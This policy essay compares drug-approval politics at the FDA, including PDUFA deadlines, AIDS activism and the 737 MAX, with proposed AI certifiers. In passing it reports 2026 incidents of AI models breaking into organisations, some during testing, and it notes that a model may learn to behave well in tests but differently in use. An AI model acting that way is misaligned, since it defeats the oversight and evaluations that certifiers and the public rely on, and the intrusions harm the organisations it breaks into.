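Fast reviews alone don't prove that certifiers responded to pressure, because a good certifier would also hurry for gravely ill patients, who lose more by waiting. The same study found faster reviews for diseases that kept people in hospital longer, and press coverage may partly reflect how serious a disease is. The comparison of asthma with arthritis is useful because asthma drugs should have been reviewed faster if severity decided the speed, but it is only one pair of diseases, and the drugs may have differed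 in how hard they were to assess.

The same difficulty affects a report by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, on nearly 200 products launched from 2004 to 2012. The FDA divisions that handled cancer drugs and antivirals approved them about twice as fast as the average, and the report found that neither extra resources nor simpler work explained the gap. Cancer and AIDS patients are well organised, as Carpenter's account requires. But they also often have a fatal disease, so a higher approval threshold may be right for them.

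Companies' political weight seems to matter less. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues examined 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000 to find out why large firms got faster approvals. Familiarity with the agency's reviewers accounted for 30–55% of the advantage, and that familiarity and the agency's favour for the first drugs for a disease together accounted for as much as 70%. They found no consistent sign that lobbying or political clout explained the rest. They attribute the favour for early drugs to pressure from patients, who press hardest when they have no treatment.

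### The AIDS protests

AIDS patients pressed the FDA harder than any patients before them. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and police arrested over 170. The organisers, ACT UP, had studied the FDA's procedures and brought specific demands, including faster access to experimental drugs and an end to trials that gave some dying patients a placebo. Carpenter and colleagues write that political pressure for AIDS drugs had waned considerably after the FDA approved the first one, AZT, in 1987. But many patients could not tolerate AZT, and the protest a year later shows that its approval had clearly not satisfied everyone.

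Within two weeks the FDA issued new rules for drugs against life-threatening diseases. A company could consult the agency early about trial design and, if the results were good enough, win approval after the second phase of human testing, without the usual large third phase. The agency had been working on the rules since the summer, when Vice President George Bush's task force on deregulation asked for them, so the protesters don't deserve all the credit. Accelerated approval followed in 1992.

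The protesters changed how some people thought about caution. One speaker quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* recalled that FDA officials had been so absorbed in protecting the public that "they didn't realize they were protecting people to death."

Unlike Klein and Tabarrok's imaginary Tommy, these patients knew their diagnosis and could name the drugs they wanted. Many were young and lived in cities where they could meet, raise money and reach reporters. Even if Wardell's estimate of thousands of heart patients was right, those patients had no comparable movement.

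Some activists came to regret the faster approvals they had won. One told the journalist Philip Hilts that they had helped to "unleash drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market" without rigorous evidence that the drugs worked. Patients who had fought the FDA over delay found that they also needed the information they would have gained by waiting.

### A date for every decision

Until 1992, people who complained of delay had to argue about how long a review should take. According to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (2002), reviews had averaged about two and a half years since 1980, and complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led Congress to pass the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). The Act made companies pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their drugs. In return, the FDA accepted review deadlines of six months for priority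 drugs, which promise a significant advance, and twelve months for the rest. The longer deadline fell to ten months in 1997. The agency has to meet the deadline for 90% of applications.

The fees gave the FDA a financial reason to meet its deadlines. Congress must renew the fees every few years, and the agency risked losing money for staff if it was late too often. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported in 2008 that they paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews. Carpenter thinks the main penalty for a single late decision is criticism, though. He told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all begin to weigh in as a deadline approaches. Missed deadlines are also easier to see than deaths during the wait, which take an expert to estimate.

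Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Some of the improvement probably came from extra reviewers rather than from fear of missing deadlines. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times New Drugs*, studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 people added to the FDA's staff. The amount of funding for staff mattered much more than its source. This also weakens the older complaint about timid officials, since part of the delay before 1992 may have come from applications waiting for a free reviewer.

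The FDA can meet a PDUFA deadline by refusing a drug, even a good one, because refusal counts as a decision. BioCentury's *PDUFA* described divisions that almost always sent companies an "approvable" letter, which could prolong a review without breaching the deadline. PDUFA therefore penalizes indecision rather than wrongful delay, which is harder to observe.

### Approvals just before the deadline

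Officials responded strongly to the new dates. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), analysed when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before PDUFA there was no such peak. For other drugs, a peak appeared at twelve months and moved to ten when the deadline did, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

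Carpenter had already studied whether these approvals were less safe. In 2008, he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months before a deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other drugs. Severe problems meant that a drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind a label can carry. According to *News Briefs*, the drugs approved at the deadline included Vioxx.

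The FDA disputed the data because its own database gave different approval times and its staff could not reproduce the results. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official, said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. If so, Carpenter's team must have put many drugs in the wrong group. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the agency, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready.

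Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records omitted others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for approvals up to 2005: 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The corrections cut the gap from more than fourfold to threefold. Only about two dozen of these drugs had severe problems, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

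The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. Approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later black box warning by 3.27 and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons by 6.92. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for the warning multiplier and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawal multiplier, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

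In the 2008 study, drugs approved just before their deadlines had more problems than drugs that missed them. If difficult drugs just took longer to review and were also more dangerous, the late drugs should have had the most problems. The researchers also found that drugs approved near the deadline were no more likely to be the first of their kind. Neither finding rules out some hidden difference, and Carpenter said that nobody could point to a single drug and show that "an extra two months would have made the difference."

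If haste was the cause, it probably did its damage at the end of the review, when the agency settles the warnings on a drug's label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels, and Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee. They accept that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm. The peaks matter more for the argument about blame, because they show that officials changed their behaviour once lateness became visible and had consequences.

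### Families, companies and the FDA

A small group of patients can win even when the agency's own scientists oppose them. In 2016 the FDA considered Exondys 51, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. InSight+'s *Strings attached to patient lobby groups* recounts that hundreds of patients and relatives packed the advisory committee's meeting. The committee still voted narrowly against approval because it saw no clear evidence that the drug worked, and FDA scientists also advised against it. Parents then took their case to Washington. The FDA approved the drug that September, while acknowledging that nobody had yet established a clinical benefit. MDedge's *Patient advocacy groups take in millions from drugmakers* reports that people saw the families as pivotal to the approval.

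The drug industry funds much of this pressure. The Intercept's *New Report Exposes Patient Advocacy Groups as a Big Pharma Scam* (2016) described an investigation by David Hilzenrath of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He found that at least 39 of 42 patient groups that had discussed review procedures with the FDA received money from drug companies, and at least 15 had industry representatives on their boards. A company afraid to antagonise its reviewers can fund a group that will complain instead, although parents of a dying child have their own reasons to complain.

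Sarepta was at the centre of another dispute in 2025. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor known for criticising weak evidence in drug approvals, took charge of the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies in May. Two teenagers had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne. After a third death, in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy, the FDA asked the company on 18 July to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed. Families objected to the halt, and conservative commentators attacked Prasad. On 28 July the agency said shipments could resume for patients who could still walk. Prasad left the FDA the next day.

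The evidence that Prasad lost his job for excessive caution is mixed. The activist Laura Loomer had campaigned against him over his past political remarks as well as his decisions, and he was back at the agency in less than two weeks. The families' role is easier to interpret because Elevidys was already on sale, so they knew what the FDA was taking away.

In February 2026 Prasad's centre refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA influenza vaccine, and Moderna made the refusal public instead of negotiating privately. About a week later the FDA agreed to review a revised application. Moderna's vaccines were already the subject of a political fight, so publicity may have been less risky for it than for a company with an obscure drug.

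### The Boeing 737 MAX

Carpenter compares the FDA with the regulators of air travel, who also have to keep the public confident in what they approve. Before the Boeing 737 MAX's first accident, nearly all the pressure favoured approval. Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing wanted to bring out the MAX quickly. It also wanted airlines to be able to use the new aircraft without retraining their pilots in simulators. Because larger engines changed how the plane handled, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

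The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

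Most of the punishment fell on Boeing. The company dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who left with about $62 million. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged one individual, a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him. House investigators severely criticised the FAA, and Congress tightened the certification rules, but no FAA official faced charges. So not every certifier can expect the career-ending penalty for wrongful approval that Miller describes at the FDA.

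Boeing and its customers knew what each month of delay would cost them, and they dealt with the FAA constantly. Passengers and most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The visible parties were those harmed by delay rather than those at risk from approval, which is the reverse of Friedman's picture. After the crashes the risk was visible too, and the FAA kept the aircraft grounded for twenty months.

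### When delay gets punished

Two divisions of the FDA's drug centre send warning letters to companies that break the rules, and nearly all the criticism they attract is for doing too little. Researchers who timed the letters found that the divisions acted faster when press coverage of the agency's protection of consumers became more critical, and more slowly when it became more favourable, though only in periods of intense coverage. This fits the critics' view of what regulators fear. But these divisions don't decide whether patients may have a new drug. When they are too strict, usually only the company that receives the letter suffers, so no group of patients has a reason to protest.

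Certifiers are blamed for delay when the people it harms can be identified, know what is being withheld and have an organisation to speak for them. AIDS patients in 1988 met all these conditions, as did the Duchenne families. A heart attack survivor in the 1970s had little reason to know that British doctors could prescribe practolol, and someone who would fall ill ten years later could not have known that the delay would matter to him.

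Even well-organised pressure may not correct the bias accurately, because people who want a product usually protest whether or not it works. Take the earlier official who expects a punishment *F* for a wrongful approval and *D* for a wrongful delay, and add a penalty *W* for withholding any product, good or bad. The official now approves when

*pF* < (1 − *p*)*D* + *W*, or *p* < (*D* + *W*) / (*F* + *D*).

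With *F* at 9 and *D* at 1, the approval threshold was 10%. A protest worth 1 raises it to 20%, and one worth 4 raises it to 50%, which is the right threshold if the two errors do equal harm. In that case, any stronger protest makes the certifier too lax, and one worth more than 9 would get a product approved even if it were certain to do harm. The same certifier can be too cautious with one product and too lax with another, depending on how strongly the people waiting for each one protest.

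## Two predictions about AI certifiers

A handful of companies know what each new AI model can do and want to use or sell it as soon as possible. A far larger number of people might benefit from it one day but have never heard of it. Writers who extend the FDA argument to AI predict that a certifier would neglect this larger group and hold back too many models. There is also a good case that the companies would get the certifier to approve models too readily. Both predictions are based on the assumption that officials avoid blame, but they differ on where the blame would come from.

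### What an AI certifier would decide

Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 for an AI certifier would let government block a model's commercial release, its training or its use inside the company if these pose "an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Mandatory tests would cover dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

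Amodei also wants a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to develop later ones, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, with an exception for safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend it. The agency would also set the capability levels that require better safeguards, but Amodei doesn't suggest any values. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei named the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as a body that could decide when to require a pause.

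In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. If he is right, delaying a model can lower *p*, the probability that it does more harm than good. Delaying a drug mostly reveals *p*, because the company can't change what the molecule does to the liver. An AI certifier that withholds approval may therefore get a safer product as well as better evidence, and fewer of its delays will be wrongful.

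Internal AI training is more private than anything a drug reviewer has to supervise. It involves a company's own staff and a lot of computers, whereas a drug trial involves hospitals, doctors and patients and, in the United States, needs advance clearance from the FDA. When Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model in late 2026, it continued smaller research projects. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei disclosed this in the notes to his essay. Without his disclosure, outsiders would have had little way to tell how complete the pause was.

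AI models also keep changing after release, whereas a tablet stays the same after the FDA approves it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that people throughout the distribution chain can change a model's behaviour, either by training it further or by building it into software that gives it new abilities. The certifier would have to decide which of these changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

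Amodei's proposal doesn't specify how much an official would have to do for a model to go ahead. A power to block, or a waiting period that ends unless an agency extends it, looks more like the 1938 drug law, under which a product went through if an official did nothing. The capability levels look more like the 1962 rule, since the developer would presumably have to satisfy someone that its safeguards were good enough. If people blame acts more than omissions, as the vaccination experiments suggest, the same certifier could be more willing to let a model through under the first kind of rule than under the second.

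### Why it might hold back too much

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, favoured something close to the 1962 rule when he said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, replied with the economists' argument about the FDA. It adds that withholding a general-purpose model could do more harm than withholding a drug for one disease, because the same model might help doctors read scans, researchers find drugs and companies repair weaknesses in their software. Withholding it could therefore slow progress across the economy.

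The blame could also be more lopsided than it is for drugs. After an AI disaster, investigators could find the document that allowed the model's release and the name of the official who signed it. The losses from delay would be much harder to find. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, Tommy dies of a disease for which a cure exists. But if a patient dies because a withheld model never helped to discover a cure, nobody can name the drug he needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He can describe the loss because the cure arrived, but even he doesn't name a person or decision responsible for the delay.

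Lost defences are another example. Suppose hackers shut down a hospital by exploiting a flaw that a withheld model would have found. The victims would be easy to identify, but they would blame the hackers, or perhaps the hospital's managers. Connecting the attack with the certifier's decision would take an expert, and even an expert could say only that the model would probably have helped.

A vague standard makes delay easier to defend, because an official can always ask for another test and nobody can show that the model has already met the standard. *Out of Control* asks what "proven safe" means, who would define it and how long the proof would take. Amodei's "unacceptable risk" raises similar questions.

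An AI certifier's review might never end. The drug agency in the earlier example stopped its review once another month was worth less to it than the 0.4 units it lost to complaints about delay. The certifier might face the same complaints while outsiders kept finding new ways to misuse models. If another month of testing always lowered the chance of a wrongful approval by half a percentage point, and the certifier would lose 100 units from a wrongful approval, each month would be worth 0.5 units to it, more than the 0.4 it would lose to complaints.

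Vague powers can also make companies cautious. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, writes for the Cato Institute that the US government faces few clear limits on how it may punish AI companies. His main concern is free speech, but a company that can't tell what will bring punishment also has reason to ask for permission it may not need and to accept delays it could have challenged. The public would then hear fewer complaints about delays than were justified.

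Delay would also use up a larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's. *Out of Control* says that models often come and go within 10 to 15 months, so a three-month review would take up 20–30% of that time. Governments are not built to move this fast. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The pace is also increasing, according to an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a delay of the same length now holds back about twice as much improvement.

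A developer might need approval from several bodies. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements and leave the states free to go further. Suppose three certifiers each had a veto, and they approved only models whose chance of doing more harm than good was below 50%, 30% and 10% respectively. The most cautious certifier would effectively decide, and a developer could release only models below the 10% limit. Small developers might not apply, because they lack the lawyers and money for a long review, and nobody would notice the loss of the models they never built.

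The public would lose less if the certifier delayed one company than if it delayed all of them. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the certifier wrongly blocked one company's model, a rival would probably soon offer the public something similar, but the blocked company might lose its lead. Most of the loss would then fall on that company, which is well able to complain. If the certifier held up every company, the public would go without the benefits of the new models for the whole delay.

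Out of Control also cites the 1988 AIDS protest as evidence of deadly caution, but the FDA's quick response to it supports the opposing view. It is unclear whether anyone would protest as effectively against delays in certifying AI.

### Why it might approve too readily

AI developers have more money than the AIDS activists did, and they know much better what they lose from a delay. A company whose model is under review has already tested it and can estimate what it would earn. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) links to a report that Anthropic expected to tell investors of more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. An AI company's shareholders would know how much money a delay was costing them, and many of its customers would know what they were missing if the company had told them about the model.

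A short delay can matter a great deal to these companies. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, and a 90-day wait would be about half of it. A rule that delayed every American company equally would not change their ranking relative to one another, but they could all still say it was helping China.

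Politicians already use this argument. According to InfoCom, Donald Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. Amodei replies that the United States can regulate carefully at home without losing its lead if it stops sending chips and chip-making equipment to China, cuts off Chinese access to its data centres and protects its companies' secrets. Even if that policy is sound, a certifier would control none of those measures and could still be blamed if the lead disappeared.

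Critics can blame a certifier for losing to China whether the withheld model was good or bad, because a dangerous model might still have kept the country ahead. This blame therefore works like *W*, the penalty for withholding any product at all. The FDA has sometimes faced complaints that Europeans got a drug first, but those complaints were not about Europeans gaining power over Americans.

The harm from a wrongful approval could be hard to trace. A model might make thousands of criminals slightly better at fraud, or do damage only after a customer has modified it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 that illustrate the difficulty. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, detected an intrusion in July, and OpenAI later attributed it to its own AI. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before reporting that its Claude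 models had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. When AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce noticed tactics it had seen in agents it attributed to OpenAI, but said it could not "confidently attribute" the attempts.

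Investigators connected most of these attacks with a named developer, often within weeks or months, but they relied heavily on developers searching their own records and admitting what they found. Several of the attacks also happened during testing, so a certifier that approved only commercial releases would have made no decision it could be blamed for. Even when the developer is known, anyone blaming the certifier must show that a careful one would have refused the model.

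Developers would also supply much of the evidence for the decision. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety document to satisfy a California law, SB 53, and another that it actually uses. He also doubts the value of testing, because the major companies already test their models and a test matters only if a bad result has consequences. Outside evaluators working within the companies may help, but he says they aren't getting all the employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

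Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who monitor banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Giving evaluators the power to block models would meet part of this objection, but it would also give companies a reason to present their evidence as favourably as possible, as they do to any official who controls their income. The evaluators would depend on that evidence, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's employees.

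If something went wrong, the certifier could share the blame with the developer. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the safety rules. This makes sense because companies would have less reason to be careful if approval protected them from lawsuits. But keeping them liable would also give the public and the courts an obvious party to blame other than the certifier, as Boeing was after the 737 MAX crashes.

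The companies would have some reasons to restrain themselves. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies try to behave well in front of the FDA because most of their future profit depends on products it has yet to approve. AI developers similarly depend on new models, so they might hesitate to attack a certifier they would soon meet again. Investors also don't always punish caution. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. But that delay was voluntary, and a company might respond differently to one an official imposed.

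Certifiers also face organised pressure against approval. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Unlike the passengers of the 737 MAX, their supporters can object to an approval before a disaster happens.

### The conditions that make drug approval work

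The same lack of information could protect a certifier from blame for either wrongful approval or wrongful delay. Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that help the FDA do its job and explain why frontier AI may not meet them. They stress that it might meet them later, as the industry develops and testing improves. They don't ask which error would be harder to detect without each condition. The inferences about blame below follow from the model of the certifier's incentives, and nobody has tested them on an AI certifier.

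Drug approval works partly because everyone can tell which product the FDA has approved. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so the agency can pool their reports and detect a harm too rare for one doctor to notice. AI models are general-purpose and easy to modify, and incident reports may concern versions that differ in important ways. Wrongful approvals of AI models are therefore probably harder to detect. If a modified model causes harm, the certifier can say it approved something else, and critics will struggle to show that the original was already dangerous.

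The FDA also knows which companies it deals with. Those companies have departments that prepare applications, keep records and answer questions, partly because regulation has required them to. The main developers of frontier models are well known too, but the businesses that put those models into products are far more numerous and may not know enough to test them. When several businesses contribute to an accident, each can blame another, which again makes a wrongful approval harder to blame on the certifier. Wrongful delay could also become harder to see if the rules discourage small developers from applying.

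The most important difference may be that drug reviewers know what to look for. AI reviewers may lack probabilities for the dangers they know about and also face others that nobody has imagined. Testers often use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn during training to behave well in tests but differently in use.

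This probably hides wrongful delay more than wrongful approval. If no one can estimate how likely a model was to cause harm, no one can prove that the certifier should have approved it. A disaster would show that an approval had turned out badly, whatever the reviewers had estimated, although the certifier could still offer the excuse that nobody had foreseen the danger. Carpenter and Ezell warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the most restrictive rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world.

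A drug regulator can also see whether companies carry out the tests it requires, though not perfectly. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite followed drugs approved in 2008 and found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. American government agencies supervise banks more intensively, and had more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. AI developers face nothing comparable, and they have reasons to withhold information about their models. If a developer didn't run a test, or kept the result private, the certifier might unknowingly approve a bad model. The error would then be harder to detect, and if it came to light, the certifier could blame the developer.

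Finally, unapproved drugs are hard to sell on a large scale because insurers won't pay for them and licensed doctors won't prescribe them, but a company could use an unapproved AI model internally without any customer noticing. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it might detect the training, but detection may become less reliable if developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. Refusal could also push development to countries where the certifier has no authority. If a model developed there caused a disaster, people would be unlikely to connect it with the refusal. Some of the harm from wrongful delay would then look like the kind of harm the certifier exists to prevent.

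Most of these gaps would make wrongful approvals harder to trace, which supports the prediction that the certifier will be lax. They would matter much less in a sudden disaster involving a famous model, because people would blame the official who approved the model even if they knew little about how it worked.

### What the predictions disagree about

The table shows how features of AI would probably change the two kinds of blame. Its entries are inferences from evidence about other certifiers, because officials don't have a long record of deciding whether companies may train or release AI models.

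| Feature | Blame for wrongful approval | Blame for wrongful delay | Pushes the certifier towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official must sign each approval | Higher | Little change | Delay |
| Harm is sudden and comes from a named model | Higher | Little change | Delay |
| Harm is gradual or comes from a modified model | Lower | Little change | Approval |
| The developer supplies the evidence and remains liable | Lower | Little change | Approval |
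| Benefits are future discoveries | Little change | Lower | Delay |
| There is no agreed measure of safety | Somewhat lower | Lower | Probably delay |
| A few rich companies know what the certifier has withheld | Little change | Higher | Approval |
| Politicians fear losing to China | Little change | Higher | Approval |
| Campaigners oppose more powerful AI | Higher | Lower | Delay |
| Training and internal use happen in private | Lower | Lower among the public, but not among developers | Probably approval |

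The two predictions differ most over who notices delay. Those who expect too much caution are thinking of patients who would benefit from later discoveries and wouldn't notice the delay, while those who expect laxity are thinking of the developer and its shareholders, who would. Both are right about those groups, but the certifier will respond to whichever can put more pressure on it, and developers have a large advantage there. A startup with no famous product and few political connections would have less of an advantage, so a certifier might be lax with the largest companies and too cautious with the rest.

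The approval threshold also depends on how easily others can trace harm to the official. The official in the earlier example approves when *p* is below (*D* + *W*)/(*F* + *D*), which is 10% when *F* is 9, *D* is 1 and there are no protests (*W* = 0). If *F* is 9 because others trace nine in ten wrongful approvals to the official, then tracing only three in ten lowers *F* to 3 and raises the threshold to 25%. If harm remains easy to trace but complaints from developers and politicians raise *W* to 2, the threshold is 30%.

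If the two errors do equal harm, the best threshold is 50%, so the official is still too cautious in both of these cases. But with both hard-to-trace harm and the complaints, the threshold rises to 75% and the official becomes too lax. The numbers are invented, but they show that one change alone may not reverse the bias. Someone who predicts laxity because companies will lobby hard may be wrong if investigators can easily trace disasters to approvals.

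The size of these penalties depends on who can dismiss the certifier. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam fears that large developers would write the rules to keep out competitors. Who oversees the officials matters just as much for the direction of the bias, because a certifier will pay most attention to complaints that reach whoever controls its job.

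If the president could dismiss the head of the agency, a president worried about China could make delay much riskier for that official. Congress might push the other way. Stanton reported that Democrats would take control of both houses in January 2027, after elections in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI. Their committees could hold hearings about dangerous approvals, much as earlier committees did with the FDA. The head of the agency might then fear being fired for refusing a model and being publicly humiliated for approving it.

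Licensed private testers would have different incentives from government agencies. If each developer could choose and pay its own tester, the developer could replace a tester it found too strict, and other testers would learn to be more lenient. If the government assigned testers and could withdraw their licences after a bad approval, the testers would have more reason to be cautious. Amodei's proposal allows for either government agencies or licensed testers, so the choice between them could affect the approval threshold as much as any safety standard in the law.

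## What the drug record shows about the cost of each error

What officials fear shows which way they are likely to lean, but not whether the standard they set is wrong. Frightened reviewers might still set roughly the right standard if bad drugs do enough harm. Finding out requires estimating how much patients lost by waiting and how much they would have lost from worse drugs. Economists have tried this several times since 1973. Some found that the FDA's caution did far more harm than it prevented, but one large correction to a single drug's death toll was enough to reverse a later result.

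### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs that contained a chemical never sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the new law requiring proof that drugs worked, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict each year's new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already introduced. He forecast about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law. A comparison with Britain provided a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

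The harm from losing 25 drugs a year depends on what they would have been worth to patients. Peltzman measured this using consumer surplus, the value of a purchase to the buyer minus its price. Suppose a new pill costs $10. Patients who believe the advertising buy 100 a month, but once they learn how well it works they buy only 60. The other 40 cost them $400 and were worth, say, $300, so exaggerated claims wasted $100 a month until patients learned the truth. A law that ensures they know it from the start saves that money. But suppose the remaining 60 pills are worth $900 to the people who buy them for $600. If the cost of testing stops the company from ever selling the pill, those patients lose $300 a month.

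Demand for new drugs had barely fallen as doctors gained experience with them, so Peltzman estimated that the waste was much smaller than the lost surplus. The net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all their drug spending. When he had to choose between assumptions, he tried to pick the one more favourable to the law. For example, he assumed that patients knew the true worth of an FDA-approved drug at once, so if demand for it grew later, he did not count the slow start as a loss.

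He also checked his results against expert opinion. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that drugs the American Medical Association's evaluators considered ineffective were more common before 1963 but made up a slightly larger share of drug sales afterwards. If the law was meant to stop patients from spending money on drugs that didn't work, this is a poor result.

The weakest part of the study is its forecast, which rests on fifteen years of data. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman attributed that drop to conditions in the drug market, and his model predicted a recovery, so he counted the lack of one as an effect of the law. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, points out that new drugs became scarcer in other countries too, and that American companies may have voluntarily become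 more careful after thalidomide. He still thinks regulation caused part of the decline. A later study by the economist Steven Wiggins, which used only data from the 1970s and so avoided the comparison with the 1950s, found that regulation had cut the number of new drugs by 60%.

The FDA objected on different grounds, telling Senator Nelson's hearings in 1973 that the number of really important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. That would mean the law had mostly kept out trivial ones. According to Seidman, Peltzman replied that the FDA's judgement of importance was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a statistically significant change.

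Nelson doubted that sales could measure a drug's value. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought it should rarely be used. Gieringer also doubts the connection between sales and health, since worthless patent medicines used to make a lot of money. This matters because the argument for the law was that doctors and patients could not judge drugs for themselves, while Peltzman assumed that they could after a few years' experience. His assumption is reasonable for a painkiller, but a doctor with a few dozen heart patients can't tell whether a drug has reduced their risk of death by a tenth.

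The 5–10% figure also leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated separately in a book. There he estimated that delays to especially effective drugs cost a further $200 million, while fewer drug accidents saved less than $50 million. These figures were much more speculative than the rest. In a 1972 dissertation, James Jondrow had reached the opposite conclusion about the law, finding that the benefits of proving effectiveness exceeded the cost of the extra tests, but he left out the cost of delay.

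### Lives lost while waiting

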